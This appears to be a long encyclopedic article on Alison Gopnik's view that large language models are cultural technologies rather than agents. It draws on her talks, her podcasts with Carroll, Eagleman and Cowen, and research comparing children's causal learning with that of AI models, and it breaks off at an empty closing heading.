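# Alison Gopnik's talks and podcast interviews on language models, children and cultural technology

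## The talks and the idea of a cultural technology

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. For about forty years she has studied how small children learn so much about the world from so little evidence. Her answer, which psychologists call the "theory theory", is that children learn much as scientists do. They form theories about what causes what, try things out, and revise their theories when the results contradict them. She helped found research on "theory of mind", the study of how children come to understand that other people have beliefs and wishes of their own. For two decades she has also worked with computer scientists on what a machine would need to learn as a child does.

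Since 2022 Gopnik has argued, mostly in talks and interviews, that the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are a new "cultural technology", not minds or even minds in the making. By this she means a tool that, like writing, print or a library, lets people use what other people have found out.

### How a large model learns

A large language model starts out as a mathematical formula with a vast number of adjustable values. Its developers gather an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into words and pieces of words. The model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" should get a higher probability than "treaty". When the model gives the real next word too low a probability, the training procedure adjusts the values slightly, repeating this many times across the whole collection.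 The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes this as fitting by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the text people wrote as probable as possible.

The model produces text by picking a likely next word, adding it, and repeating. A prompt, the text a user types in, narrows down what is likely to come next. The model also treats different-looking contexts as similar, which, according to Shalizi, is why it can respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training text. So when Gopnik calls these systems summaries, she doesn't mean that they store passages and reproduce them. Image models learn in a related way from images and the words that go with them.

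A further stage uses human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings as a reward, so that answers of the kind people liked become more probable. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of paid raters in the tens of thousands. After this stage, the model no longer simply reproduces the patterns of its training text, because its answers also lean towards what raters approve of. For Gopnik, the important point is that the ratings are human judgments too.

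### Where she has made the case

Gopnik took up the theme a few months before ChatGPT appeared, in a sixteen-minute talk at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. *Large Language Models as a Cultural Technology* (Gopnik, 2022) presented the models as a way of passing on accumulated human information in compact form. The institute lists the video under 14 July 2022, about two months before her seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems.

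Gopnik settled on her wording early. In *Imitation and Innovation in AI*, Gopnik (2023) told a Bristol audience that the question of whether language models are intelligent agents is the wrong one to ask. Two months later, she used nearly the same sentences to announce *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies* (Gopnik, 2023), a keynote for computational linguists.

Gopnik's long interviews date from 2025. The physicist Sean Carroll talked with her mostly about children in *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*. She gave the fullest spoken version of her AI argument to the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, and the economist Tyler Cowen disputed the argument in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology, and Rethinking*. In 2026 she spoke to film-makers and writers at a Los Angeles salon, which the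 John Templeton Foundation reported on, and to the public at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in Hay.

| Date | Host and audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2022 | Simons Institute, "AI and Humanity"; academic researchers | Language models pass on information well and do badly on simple reasoning tasks |
| 12 September 2022 | Santa Fe Institute seminar; researchers | An early presentation of the cultural-technology view |
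| 4 May 2023 | University of Bristol lecture; academic audience | Young children beat AI systems at a task of exploring causes |
| 12 July 2023 | Association for Computational Linguistics, Toronto; language-technology researchers | Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for these systems |
| 17 March 2025 | Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast; general listeners | Large models do only the imitation part of cultural transmission |
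| 19 May 2025 | Eagleman's *Inner Cosmos* podcast; general listeners | The whole argument, from stone soup to markets |
| 30 October 2025 (recorded) | Cowen's *Conversations with Tyler* podcast; general listeners | Her defence of the view against newer AI results |
| March 2026 (reported) | Science & Entertainment Exchange salon, Los Angeles; scientists, film-makers, writers | The story of the runaway artificial mind distracts from real worries |
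| 2026 | HowTheLightGetsIn, Hay; festival public | People learn by experimenting, playing and caring |

After Hay, Gopnik (2026) retold the argument through three stories in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, which she wrote for a magazine from Microsoft AI in July 2026. A Berkeley start-up programme has also advertised a talk by her, *Intelligence and Consciousness in AI and Children w/ Dr. Alison Gopnik*, with questions from the audience.

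### From learning to a category mistake

Gopnik's argument starts with the observation that many animals pass on some information, but no other species passes on or accumulates as much over the generations. She credits the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd with the idea that this, more than individual cleverness, is the great human gift. Her favourite example is the grandmother, who tells the young what she has learned over a long life so that they can build on it.

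Some inventions change how that learning happens. Gopnik told Eagleman that writing let people learn from grandmothers far away in space and time. Print, libraries and internet search each extended that reach. Brown's *Rethinking AI* reports a 2023 talk in which Gopnik defined a cultural technology as a tool for using the knowledge, skills and information that people have accumulated through history. For Shalizi, every technology is cultural in a weak sense, since people teach it to one another, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know. By that narrower definition, Wikipedia is a cultural technology even if its effects turn out to be modest, while the steam engine is not, however much it changed society.

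Large models are the latest in this series. Around the year 2000, Gopnik told Eagleman, nearly every medium turned into bits, and anyone could copy and send its contents at almost no cost. After that, it was a matter of time before someone found a new way to search and condense it all. She says that systems that work with images likewise draw on the pictures people have put online, and do not see anything themselves. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. Through the chatbot, that person is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, the writers of millions of other letters, and the workers who rated the answers.

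She concludes from this that calling a large model an intelligent agent is a category mistake, the philosophers' term for treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Gilbert Ryle, who popularized the term in 1949, imagined a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. The visitor has seen the buildings but misunderstands what sort of thing a university is. Gopnik makes the same kind of claim about large models. If she is right, asking how intelligent a chatbot is resembles asking how intelligent print is. Her objection therefore differs from the more common complaint that AI is not yet clever enough.

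The argument also needs the premise that large models lack the abilities that make something an agent. Passing on other people's knowledge doesn't by itself rule out agency, since a grandmother does this and is plainly an agent. According to Farrell and colleagues, agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Shalizi adds that instructing a model to be an agent only yields text of the kind that tends to follow such an instruction. Whether large models lack these abilities is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a chatbot that replies once and the same model running in a loop, where it takes actions and reads the results. Gopnik's main evidence for the premise comes from experiments with children.

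### Golem, soup, library and Socrates

Gopnik usually begins with two folktales. In the first, a rabbi in Prague makes a golem, a man of clay, and brings it to life to protect his community, but it eventually runs mad. She says people told such stories long before there were machines, and the stories never end well. She uses the golem to explain why people talk about superintelligent AI as they do. In her account, they are fitting a new technology into an old plot about a lifeless thing that comes to life. This explains why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

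Gopnik tells the story of stone soup instead. Visitors ask a village for food, and the villagers say they have none to spare. The visitors boil stones in a pot and say the soup would be much better with an onion and a carrot. One villager fetches them, others bring barley, buttermilk and a chicken, and in the end the whole village marvels at a soup made from stones.

In the version she told both Carroll and Eagleman, the visitors are technology companies, and they promise to make artificial general intelligence from a few algorithms. The stones are algorithms such as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's values, and the transformer, the design of the network. The companies say it would go better with data, and computer users supply the texts and pictures they have put on the internet. The system still gives stupid answers, so people rate them. Gopnik says whole villages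 in Kenya do this for very small sums. The system still makes mistakes, so users learn to word their questions carefully, which the industry calls prompt engineering. Then the companies announce that they have made intelligence from algorithms alone.

She calls this a debunking story and also a positive one, because the soup is real and no villager could have made it alone. It works best for showing how much human labour goes unseen and who deserves credit. But it understates what the algorithms contribute. The stones add nothing to the soup, whereas the same text produced no fluent chatbot until the algorithms improved, and Farrell and colleagues themselves call the algorithms "relatively simple though powerful". The fact that the text came from people also doesn't settle what a model can do, since a child's mind is full of things that came from other people too.

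The library example addresses the category mistake more directly. Gopnik asks who knows more, you or the Berkeley library. The library holds far more knowledge than any reader could carry, but it isn't the sort of thing that knows, as a person does, partly by consulting it. She needs this distinction between holding information and knowing something whenever a model outscores people on an exam. When Cowen said that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would beat him on an economics test, she answered with the library and then with the legal code, which contains more law than any lawyer remembers but which nobody takes for a lawyer. The weak point is that a library doesn't compose an answer to a question nobody has asked before, and Cowen pressed her on that.

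Gopnik finds a precedent for mistaking a medium for a person in Plato's *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates complains that written words seem to speak as though they were intelligent, but when a reader questions them, "they go on telling just the same thing forever", in the translation that Brown records. He also feared that people would stop memorising and would believe things because they had read them. Gopnik thinks he was right about a good deal of this, since hardly anyone now learns Homer by heart. She takes the passage to show that language tempts us to imagine a speaker, whatever the medium. A chatbot makes the temptation much stronger because it replies when questioned, so Socrates' test of whether a thing can answer back would no longer distinguish it from a person.

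### Markets, bureaucracies and elections

The 2025 paper in *Science* presented the idea in academic form and broadened it. Gopnik wrote it with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the sociologist James Evans and Shalizi, who says he had been recommending her view for some years. Her earlier examples were all media, which store and carry what people say. The paper added social institutions that condense what people know and want into something new.

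Their first case is the price of a good, an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Thousands of producers and buyers each know only a little about costs, shortages and their own wishes, and the price sums this up in one number that everyone can act on. In Gopnik's spoken version, two people in a foraging society haggle over turnips and beads and must work out the bargain afresh each time, while a market does this for billions of people. Elections turn scattered opinions into a decision about who governs. According to the anthropologist James Scott, bureaucracies sort a complicated population into categories that a state can handle.

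The paper calls all these summaries "lossy" because they leave things out, and no one can reconstruct the original information from them. These omissions can do harm. Central banks watched a few key variables before 2008, and the paper traces the financial crisis in part to instabilities in housing that those variables left out. Market prices may likewise omit the damage from carbon emissions. A large model is also a lossy summary of its training text. Because its makers fit it to reproduce what is typical, it will tend to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. The paper raises the concern that this could make culture more uniform, but also suggests that researchers could use the models to find connections across fields that no single reader would notice.

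This seems to be the strongest addition to her case, because it fixes the weakness in the library comparison. A price contains information that no participant knew beforehand, yet producing it takes no mind. So a large model could generate new and useful results without being an agent. The paper suggests that people resist this idea because they find large impersonal systems hard to think about and turn them into characters. It describes chatbots as successors to "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". But the comparison also leaves some room for seeing models as agents, since companies are social technologies too, and it is not obviously a mistake to say that a company pursues goals. The paper notes that the law even grants companies a kind of personhood.

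### A large change, with agents still possible

When Gopnik calls AI a "cultural technology", she is suggesting that it could matter a great deal, though listeners could hear the term as dismissive. She told Cowen that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent but bringing one home probably won't change the world much, while print, a cultural technology, changed it radically "for good or for ill". She pointed out to Eagleman that people create new intelligent agents all the time by having children.

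Gopnik uses the history of print to show how large its effects were and how they mixed good and bad. She says Luther was dangerous because he printed his ideas, since nailing a notice to a church door was ordinary in his day. Cheap pamphlets later spread the arguments behind the American Revolution. Citing the historian Robert Darnton, she adds that most of what pamphleteers produced in France was libel, lies and soft pornography. Farrell and colleagues are more cautious about large models, saying that no one yet knows whether they will matter as much as print or markets did, but that seeing them as the same kind of technology suggests they could be more important.

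Gopnik does not claim that artificial agents are impossible. The *Science* paper states that there is no reason in principle why a machine could not discover truths about the world as people do, given that human brains manage it. It mentions robotics as a field where researchers are trying to achieve this, and describes every existing system as very far from the human abilities. Gopnik told Eagleman that building such an agent would be much harder than building a large model, and she doubted that larger models of the same design would produce one.

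In Los Angeles, someone asked Gopnik what would change her mind. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she named a system that could explore the external world on its own and change what it thought because of what it found, as a two-year-old does. In a November 2025 lecture at Berkeley, released as a podcast by UC Berkeley News (2026), she said that a machine with the same kind of intelligence as people would also have to develop over time, in the care of humans or other intelligent agents.

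## What children do that she says language models do not

Gopnik's view that large models are not agents depends on a comparison with small children, which she explained at greatest length to Carroll in March 2025. She said that small children have a different kind of intelligence from adults, rather than being unfinished adults, and that they are good at finding out how the world works and bad at getting things done.

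### Exploring first, exploiting later

Computer scientists call these two activities exploration and exploitation. Exploration means trying things to learn how the world works, while exploitation means using what you already know to get results. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) gives the example of choosing between a reliable restaurant and an untried one. The reliable restaurant gives you a good meal but no new information, while the untried one may disappoint you or may be better than any you know.

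The same tension comes up in a search for ideas. The possible solutions to a problem are like a landscape, with better solutions higher up. A cautious searcher takes small steps and keeps only those that lead uphill. This is quick, but the searcher can get stuck on a low hill, where every step leads down, even though there is a much higher peak farther away. A searcher who jumps around at random wastes a lot of effort but might land near the higher peak.

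Simulated annealing is a standard way to combine the two. The program tries a random change to its current solution and always keeps an improvement. It also keeps some changes that make the solution worse, with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is how much worse the result is and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. When $T$ is high, the program accepts almost any change and searches widely. As $T$ falls, it accepts fewer bad changes and settles on one peak. The name comes from metalworking, where heating metal and then cooling it makes it more robust.

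Gopnik told Carroll that childhood is "evolution's way of doing simulated annealing". In this picture, a four-year-old's odd remarks, pretend games and wandering attention belong to the hot phase of the search. Adults support this phase by feeding and protecting the child, whose brain uses more than 60 percent of the calories the body burns at rest, compared with about 20 percent in an adult. She also contrasts crows, which are clever and spend a year or two as fledglings, with chickens, which mature within weeks and learn little. One exception is the octopus, which is clever without a long childhood. Gopnik acknowledges in the 2020 paper that a long childhood might be just a by-product of growing a large brain.

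She shows AI researchers a slide that reads "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" because of this trade-off. If exploring well gets in the way of exploiting well, there is no single quantity called intelligence that a company could keep increasing by adding computing power. This is a good argument against ranking children, adults and machines on one scale, but a weaker one against the possibility of a machine that can do most of what people do, which is what many people mean by artificial general intelligence. Simulated annealing is a single procedure that explores and then exploits, and a computer could run both kinds of search side by side.

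### The blicket detector

Much of Gopnik's evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that she says costs about thirty dollars. It lights up and plays music when certain objects, the "blickets", are on top of it, usually because a graduate student is pressing a button under the table. The child has to work out which objects are blickets and what rule the box follows. Since both the box and the word are new, the child can't rely on what other people have said about them.

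Watching the box doesn't always show what makes it light up. If a red block and a blue block are both on it every time it lights up, the cause could be only the red block, only the blue block, either one, or both together. Seeing the pair light it again leaves all four possibilities open, but trying the blue block alone rules out two of them, whether or not the box lights up.

Outside the laboratory, a correlation can also come from a hidden common cause. A barometer falls before a storm because both depend on air pressure, and moving its needle by hand won't bring rain. Gopnik uses an account of causation in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others expressed this in diagrams called causal Bayes nets, with arrows from causes to effects. An intervention cuts the arrows that lead into whatever the experimenter sets by hand, such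 as the one from air pressure to the needle. For about twenty years Gopnik has used these diagrams to work out what a child should conclude from a given pattern of evidence, and she finds that children largely reach those conclusions.

Even toddlers treat actions differently from sequences of events. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. When the experimenters asked for the light, the children pushed the car into the block. When the car had instead moved by itself, the children looked towards the light, so they had learned that it would follow, but they didn't try to turn it on.

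Gopnik and her co-authors write that a language model might predict that "fire" and "smoke" go together without any conception that fire causes smoke. But besides recording which things occurred together, text contains reports of what people did and what happened as a result, and plain statements that fire causes smoke. Researchers therefore have to test what a model can learn from text, rather than infer it from the limits of passive observation.

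### When the unlikely answer is right

Gopnik told Carroll that four-year-olds are better than undergraduates at finding unlikely solutions. The evidence comes from an experiment that Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and others published in 2014. Some preschool children and adults first saw that single blocks set off a box, while others saw that only a combination did. They then saw new blocks in a pattern that fitted both rules, and had to set off the box themselves.

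Both groups at first thought the single-block rule more likely, and they did equally well when the evidence pointed to it. When the evidence pointed to combinations, the children put the right combinations on the box and the adults mostly did not. Gopnik's group later found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru and low-income children in the United States. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) extended the test through adolescence and found that openness to the unlikely rule dropped then. But teenagers were more open than schoolchildren or adults to unlikely explanations of other people's behaviour.

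In another experiment described in Gopnik's 2020 review, some blocks brought rewards and others brought losses, depending on two features together. Black striped blocks were bad, for example, but black spotted ones were good. After one loss, adults tended to avoid all black blocks, so they never found out that some were good. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks despite the losses, and so learned the rule.

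The adults' weakness depends partly on how they get their evidence. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, again including Gopnik, renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let 102 adults test four objects however they liked. Another 102 watched tests chosen by someone in the first group. Under the combination rule, 69 percent of those who explored picked exactly the right objects, against 45 percent of those who watched. No children took part, so the study doesn't show whether children or adults would do better if both could explore. But it suggests that the children's advantage may be limited to when someone else chooses the evidence.

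### The 2023 tests of language models

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) added language models to the comparison in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They use "imitation" to mean generalising within what people already know, and "innovation" to mean going beyond it. They used a tool task to try to separate the two.

One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The teapot works because you can trace its round bottom. People associate the ruler with a compass, but it doesn't help, and the stove is irrelevant. In the other half of the task, the question was which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The children, aged three to seven, saw the problems as animations. The models got the text of each problem six times, once for every order of the options, because the order affected their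 answers.

| Participants | Picked the associated object | Picked the object with a useful new function |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9 percent, far below the roughly 33 percent expected from random choice, which suggests that it was choosing the wrong object by association. GPT-4 did much better. It trailed the children by about nine points on new functions, but the standard errors were three and four points, so chance could explain the difference. Its twenty-point gap to the adults is much less likely to be due to chance.

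The paper's first version, *Imitation versus Innovation* (May 2023), had no GPT-4 results but included a test of DALL-E 2, which makes images from captions. DALL-E 2 could draw people using ordinary tools reasonably well, but it couldn't put the scene together when the caption named an unusual tool.

The causal comparison used an on-screen blicket detector. Even four-year-olds who were free to experiment worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to set off the detector. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models didn't find the correct general rule. Two reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from rewards, also failed to find it, even after far more training than any child had.

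The comparison was uneven. The children chose their own tests, while the language models only read about them, and Samiei and colleagues later found that adults also do worse when they can only watch. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues say they didn't ask the children to name the rule, because young children find such questions hard to answer. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik report that some models cited the laboratory's own blicket papers, so descriptions of the test were already in the models' training text.

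### Newer models on the same kind of task

The models from 2023 have all been superseded, and researchers have since let newer ones do their own experiments. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models explore a blicket task. The models reliably found the rule when any one blicket was enough to activate the box, but struggled when it took a combination. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that adults have the same bias, while young children are more open. That would fit Gopnik's account, since a system that learns from adults' writing could easily pick up adults' assumptions.

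A year later the best model did far better. Samiei and colleagues gave six models the nexiom task, with 24 trials under each rule, and counted a trial as correct only if the model got both the objects and the rule right. GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials under the combination rule and in all 24 when one object was enough. The adults who explored for themselves scored 34 of 51 and 48 of 51, respectively. Most of the other models had trouble with combinations, and DeepSeek's chat model got one of those trials right.

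The paper emphasizes that even strong models stayed below the top human performers, but it defined that group by perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten it. The top group's lead in efficiency is more informative. In successful combination trials, the top group needed 8.5 tests on average, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5 and 11.2 for successful adults as a whole.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than twenty models with people on a different causal task, judging events that have two possible causes. If the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but people typically lower their estimate too little. Most of the models didn't share this bias and followed rules more closely than people did. The questions supply the causal structure, so they test whether a model can use one but not whether it can discover one.

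Gopnik told Carroll that language models have none of the abilities that let children learn as they do. The systems don't experiment in the world, she said, or create abstract causal models that they can use to generalise. The 2023 results support this for the models of that time, but they can't show that no large model could succeed. GPT-5 has now done well on a test closely related to her laboratory's.

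Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argued that people could in principle learn by imitation anything a model can learn from text alone. By that reasoning, finding a hidden rule by experiment may be partly a skill people learn from their culture. GPT-5 is not a clean test of this, because its training went beyond predicting text and because renaming the blickets doesn't disguise an experimental design that researchers have described in print for decades.

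A narrower version of her claim is still open, because none of these tests measured whether a model can decide what is worth finding out, as a toddler does. In the nexiom task, someone else supplied the objects, the machine and the question. The title of the 2023 paper described what children can do and models "cannot (yet)". Gopnik's July 2026 essay adds the story of a digital child to those of the golem and the stone soup. Its title has no "yet", although the GPT-5 results had come out the month before.

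### Children and AI agents in a game like Minecraft

Gopnik also told Carroll about putting children and AI agents into Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, and said the children were much better at exploring it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), which Gopnik co-authored, reports such a comparison in a similar game called Crafter. It analysed the play of 26 children, aged eight to twelve, and 24 adults, who had up to twenty minutes, no stated goal and no visible score.

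The agents were reinforcement-learning programs, not language models, and each trained for a million steps. One type earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, another for visiting varied ones, and a third for staying alive and unlocking achievements such as making a tool.

Adults outscored the first two types on every measure, and outscored the children on all but one. The agents that earned rewards for achievements matched the adults on the average number unlocked per game. The clearest difference was speed, since the agents needed more than a hundred times as many interactions as people did to reach similar performance. That supports Gopnik's claim that children explore efficiently. But 77 percent of the children had already played Minecraft, which gave them a head start. The researchers also left out children under eight because the game was too hard for them.

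### Empowerment as a reward for learning

A machine that learned like a child would need some reason to explore. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards useful outcomes, as cheese rewards a mouse in a maze. Gopnik thinks this is too narrow, because a learner that seeks only cheese won't explore enough to understand the maze. But a machine rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching television static, because static is always new.

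The reward she favours is empowerment, which Daniel Polani and colleagues proposed in research on how intelligence might evolve. It measures how much varied and predictable effect an agent's actions can have. Lidayan and colleagues define it for a situation $s$ as

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S';A \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the outcome that follows, and $I$ is their mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all possible distributions $p(a)$, which give the probability of choosing each available action.

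If a toy has four buttons and each always plays its own sound, pressing them equally often makes the four sounds equally likely. That is 2 bits of uncertainty, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of four sounds. Knowing which button the child pressed removes all of it, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If every button instead plays one of the four sounds at random, knowing the button removes none of the uncertainty, and the empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if all four buttons play the same sound, because there is no uncertainty to remove. A child who presses only one button on the first toy learns nothing about the others, but the empowerment is still 2 bits, because it is the maximum over all the ways the child could press the buttons.

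Babies seem to enjoy this kind of control. In the 1970s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to infants' feet, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. Yiu, Allen and colleagues point out that in such studies infants kept kicking even when they only glanced at the mobile to check that it still worked. In a more recent study, infants alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement to watch but showed them what their kicks did. Infants in another experiment smiled and cooed when they controlled the effect, but not when it happened independently of them.

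Yiu, Allen and colleagues closely link seeking empowerment to learning causes, since a cause is something you can change to get a predictable change in something else. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines for making stars. The first always made stars of the same size, the second made stars whose size matched the slot, and the third made stars of random sizes. Asked which machine to keep for making new things, 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults chose the second, whose output was both varied and controllable.

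For play, 59 percent of the adults still chose that machine, but the children split evenly among all three. Gopnik had told Carroll that children seem to like playing with machines that are surprising in a systematic way, and this result doesn't support that. In the Crafter study, people who explored more successfully also had higher empowerment scores, which is some support for empowerment as a motive. But good players may gain control of a game without seeking it for its own sake.

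Building a machine that learns causes based on this idea will take more theory. Yiu, Allen and colleagues write that causal Bayes nets describe how to build a model from evidence but not how to use it to choose the next experiment. Agents that seek empowerment choose actions but typically cannot build a causal model from the results.

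## Whether language models can reason and discover

Gopnik argues from what large models lack compared with a child. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Cowen started instead from what the models can already do. He and Gopnik discussed AI for only a few minutes, but he pressed her harder than Eagleman had in the spring.

### The exchange with Tyler Cowen

Gopnik had just said that generative AI gives you a summary of what everyone on the internet has said. Cowen disagreed. He pointed out that the *Science* paper hadn't considered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He said these models could prove some theorems, and that almost every day an AI produced a scientific finding, often minor, that hadn't been on the internet.

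Gopnik replied that reasoning models work the same way as the others. The internet contains many records of people working through problems, so a model can find the general pattern in their steps and reproduce it elsewhere. This reply can account for answers nobody has written down, because a pattern of steps such as long multiplication gives the right product even for two numbers no one has multiplied before. But with it she also concedes much of Cowen's point, since applying general methods to new problems is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

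Her reply also leaves out a stage of training. Developers give a reasoning model many problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model tries each problem repeatedly, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. It can therefore learn to use steps that are rare in human writing, as long as they work. Cowen made a vaguer version of this point when he said that even the people who build the systems can't see exactly how they work, but find that they reason better as they are scaled up. This makes it hard for anyone to be sure that the models only copy, though it doesn't show that their reasoning is original.

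Gopnik agreed that picking up patterns "in this mysterious way" was important, but said that neither people nor animals work like that. She said she would be impressed if the models were designing experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen asked whether they weren't already doing that in biology. Gopnik didn't address the example, but compared the models to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication, and added that they were often bad at basic arithmetic. Such uneven ability is some evidence that models don't work as people do, but it didn't prevent them from going on to do advanced mathematics.

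Cowen then argued from performance, saying that GPT-5 Pro would beat a very good human lawyer on a typical query and a prospective doctor on a medical exam. Gopnik answered that a legal code isn't a lawyer. That is a fairly good reply to the exam example, because exams mostly test knowledge that someone has already written down. So Cowen said he could make up an economics problem that no one had ever seen and give it to the model and to human economists, and the model would mostly win.

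Gopnik asked whether the model would arrive at a new insight about economics or just use the apparatus that economists already have. Cowen replied that the demand curve would still slope downwards, but the model would get the answer and the humans might not. Gopnik said that depended on the humans, and that we would have to see what happened. New Savanna's *Alison Gopnik, a conversation with Tyler Cowen* (2026), a blog post that leans towards her side, adds that Cowen had invented the problem, which gave the model a bounded space to work in. The post compares this to simulated annealing, with Cowen doing the wide, high-temperature search and the model filling in the details.

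A new insight does differ from the skilled use of old tools, but requiring one is a demanding standard. Gopnik had told Cowen earlier that scientists go back and forth between wild ideas and filling in details. Much of economics is filling in details, and economists are clearly reasoning when they do it. Her question is a good test of discovery, but it doesn't answer Cowen's claim that the models reason.

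### Whether the models aim at truth

Gopnik also argues from how developers train language models. A model's objective function, the quantity that training is meant to increase, is first the probability of text that people wrote and later the approval of human raters, neither of which is the same as truth. She told Cowen that this is why reasoning models still "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently, while even a baby is trying to get at the truth. With Eagleman, she questioned the word "hallucinate" because the models aren't designed to tell truth from falsehood.

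She makes a related point about how models produce variety. As in annealing, there is a temperature setting, $T$. If the model gives word $i$ the probability $p_i$, the program picks that word with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Raising the temperature $T$ from 1 to 2 changes these to about 67 and 33 percent. The less likely word now comes up more often, whether or not it makes sense. Gopnik contrasts this with a four-year-old who saw the clock on top of Berkeley's bell tower and wondered why anyone had put it so high. He decided it must be up there so that the students and children couldn't break it. An adult wouldn't think of that, but it's a plausible explanation. She says nobody has a very good account of how children come up with such ideas.

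Cowen replied that hallucination rates were "plummeting". That addresses a complaint about reliability, but Gopnik was talking about what models are trained to do, and a model could make fewer errors simply because raters penalize errors.

A more direct objection is that the training objective doesn't determine what a system can eventually do. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, not believing the truth, and it still produced the curious babies that Gopnik studies. A model that has to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook will do better if it gets the chemistry right. In subjects where a program can check answers, developers can also reward those that pass, which is much closer to rewarding truth than rewarding a rater's approval is.

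### Contact with the world

Gopnik told Cowen that she liked the idea of ChatGPT as "Derrida's revenge", after the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. She was referring to the postmodernist idea that text is all you need and you don't have to worry about whether it connects to any reality outside itself. She said a chatbot turns lots of text into more text without quite making that connection.

She contrasted large models with robots, which have to get their data from the physical world, as two-year-olds do. In 2025 she saw a giant gap between the two. She told Eagleman that robotics was progressing, but much more slowly, and was still very far from what every baby does. She has a video of her son at about two, trying to eat a whole avocado with a spoon. He bangs the spoon on the side, picks the avocado up and turns it over. Much of this doesn't help him eat the avocado, but he learns what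 spoons and avocados do.

Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many things people find hard, such as chess, are fairly easy for computers, while things people take for granted are much harder to automate. Gopnik's example is that picking up a chess piece and putting it on the board is harder for a machine than playing the game. She also expected even great chess programs to struggle with two things a child can do, finding the right pieces in a mixed-up box and coping when someone announces that pawns may now move as many squares as they like. The rule change is a fair example for a program built only to play chess, but handling the pieces is a better one because a user can explain a new rule to a large model in one sentence.

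Text has some contact with reality, because people wrote much of it after looking at things. A model gets that contact second-hand, as most of us do with quarks. Gopnik could accept this, because second-hand knowledge is what a cultural technology provides. But second-hand knowledge may not be enough to answer a question about the world that nobody has looked into yet. When Eagleman brought up Einstein imagining himself riding on a photon, she replied that people also had to go out and measure eclipses to confirm the theory. A mathematical proof needs no such measurement, so mathematics is a poor test of this part of her argument.

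### Filling the gaps in what people know

Eagleman agreed with most of this, but he thought recombination could do more than Gopnik allowed. A model can sometimes fill gaps in what people have written by working out what lies between known points. He and some colleagues had been asking models for hypotheses about strange scientific questions, and he called the answers "pretty creative". He didn't think a model could step outside human knowledge altogether, as Einstein had. When he later suggested that human authors also remix what they have taken in, Gopnik said their books wouldn't be worth reading if they only summarized what came before.

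He also predicted a third wave of AI. The first had learned games such as chess and Go by playing them millions of times, and the second had learned from what people had written. The third would run experiments and learn from the results. He suggested revisiting the conversation in 2028. Gopnik thought children were a good model for such systems, but she also thought that language models were reaching their limits and that the field might be heading for another "AI winter", a period when progress and interest decline. She said this in May 2025, and nothing like a winter had come by the end of 2026.

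### Two different tests

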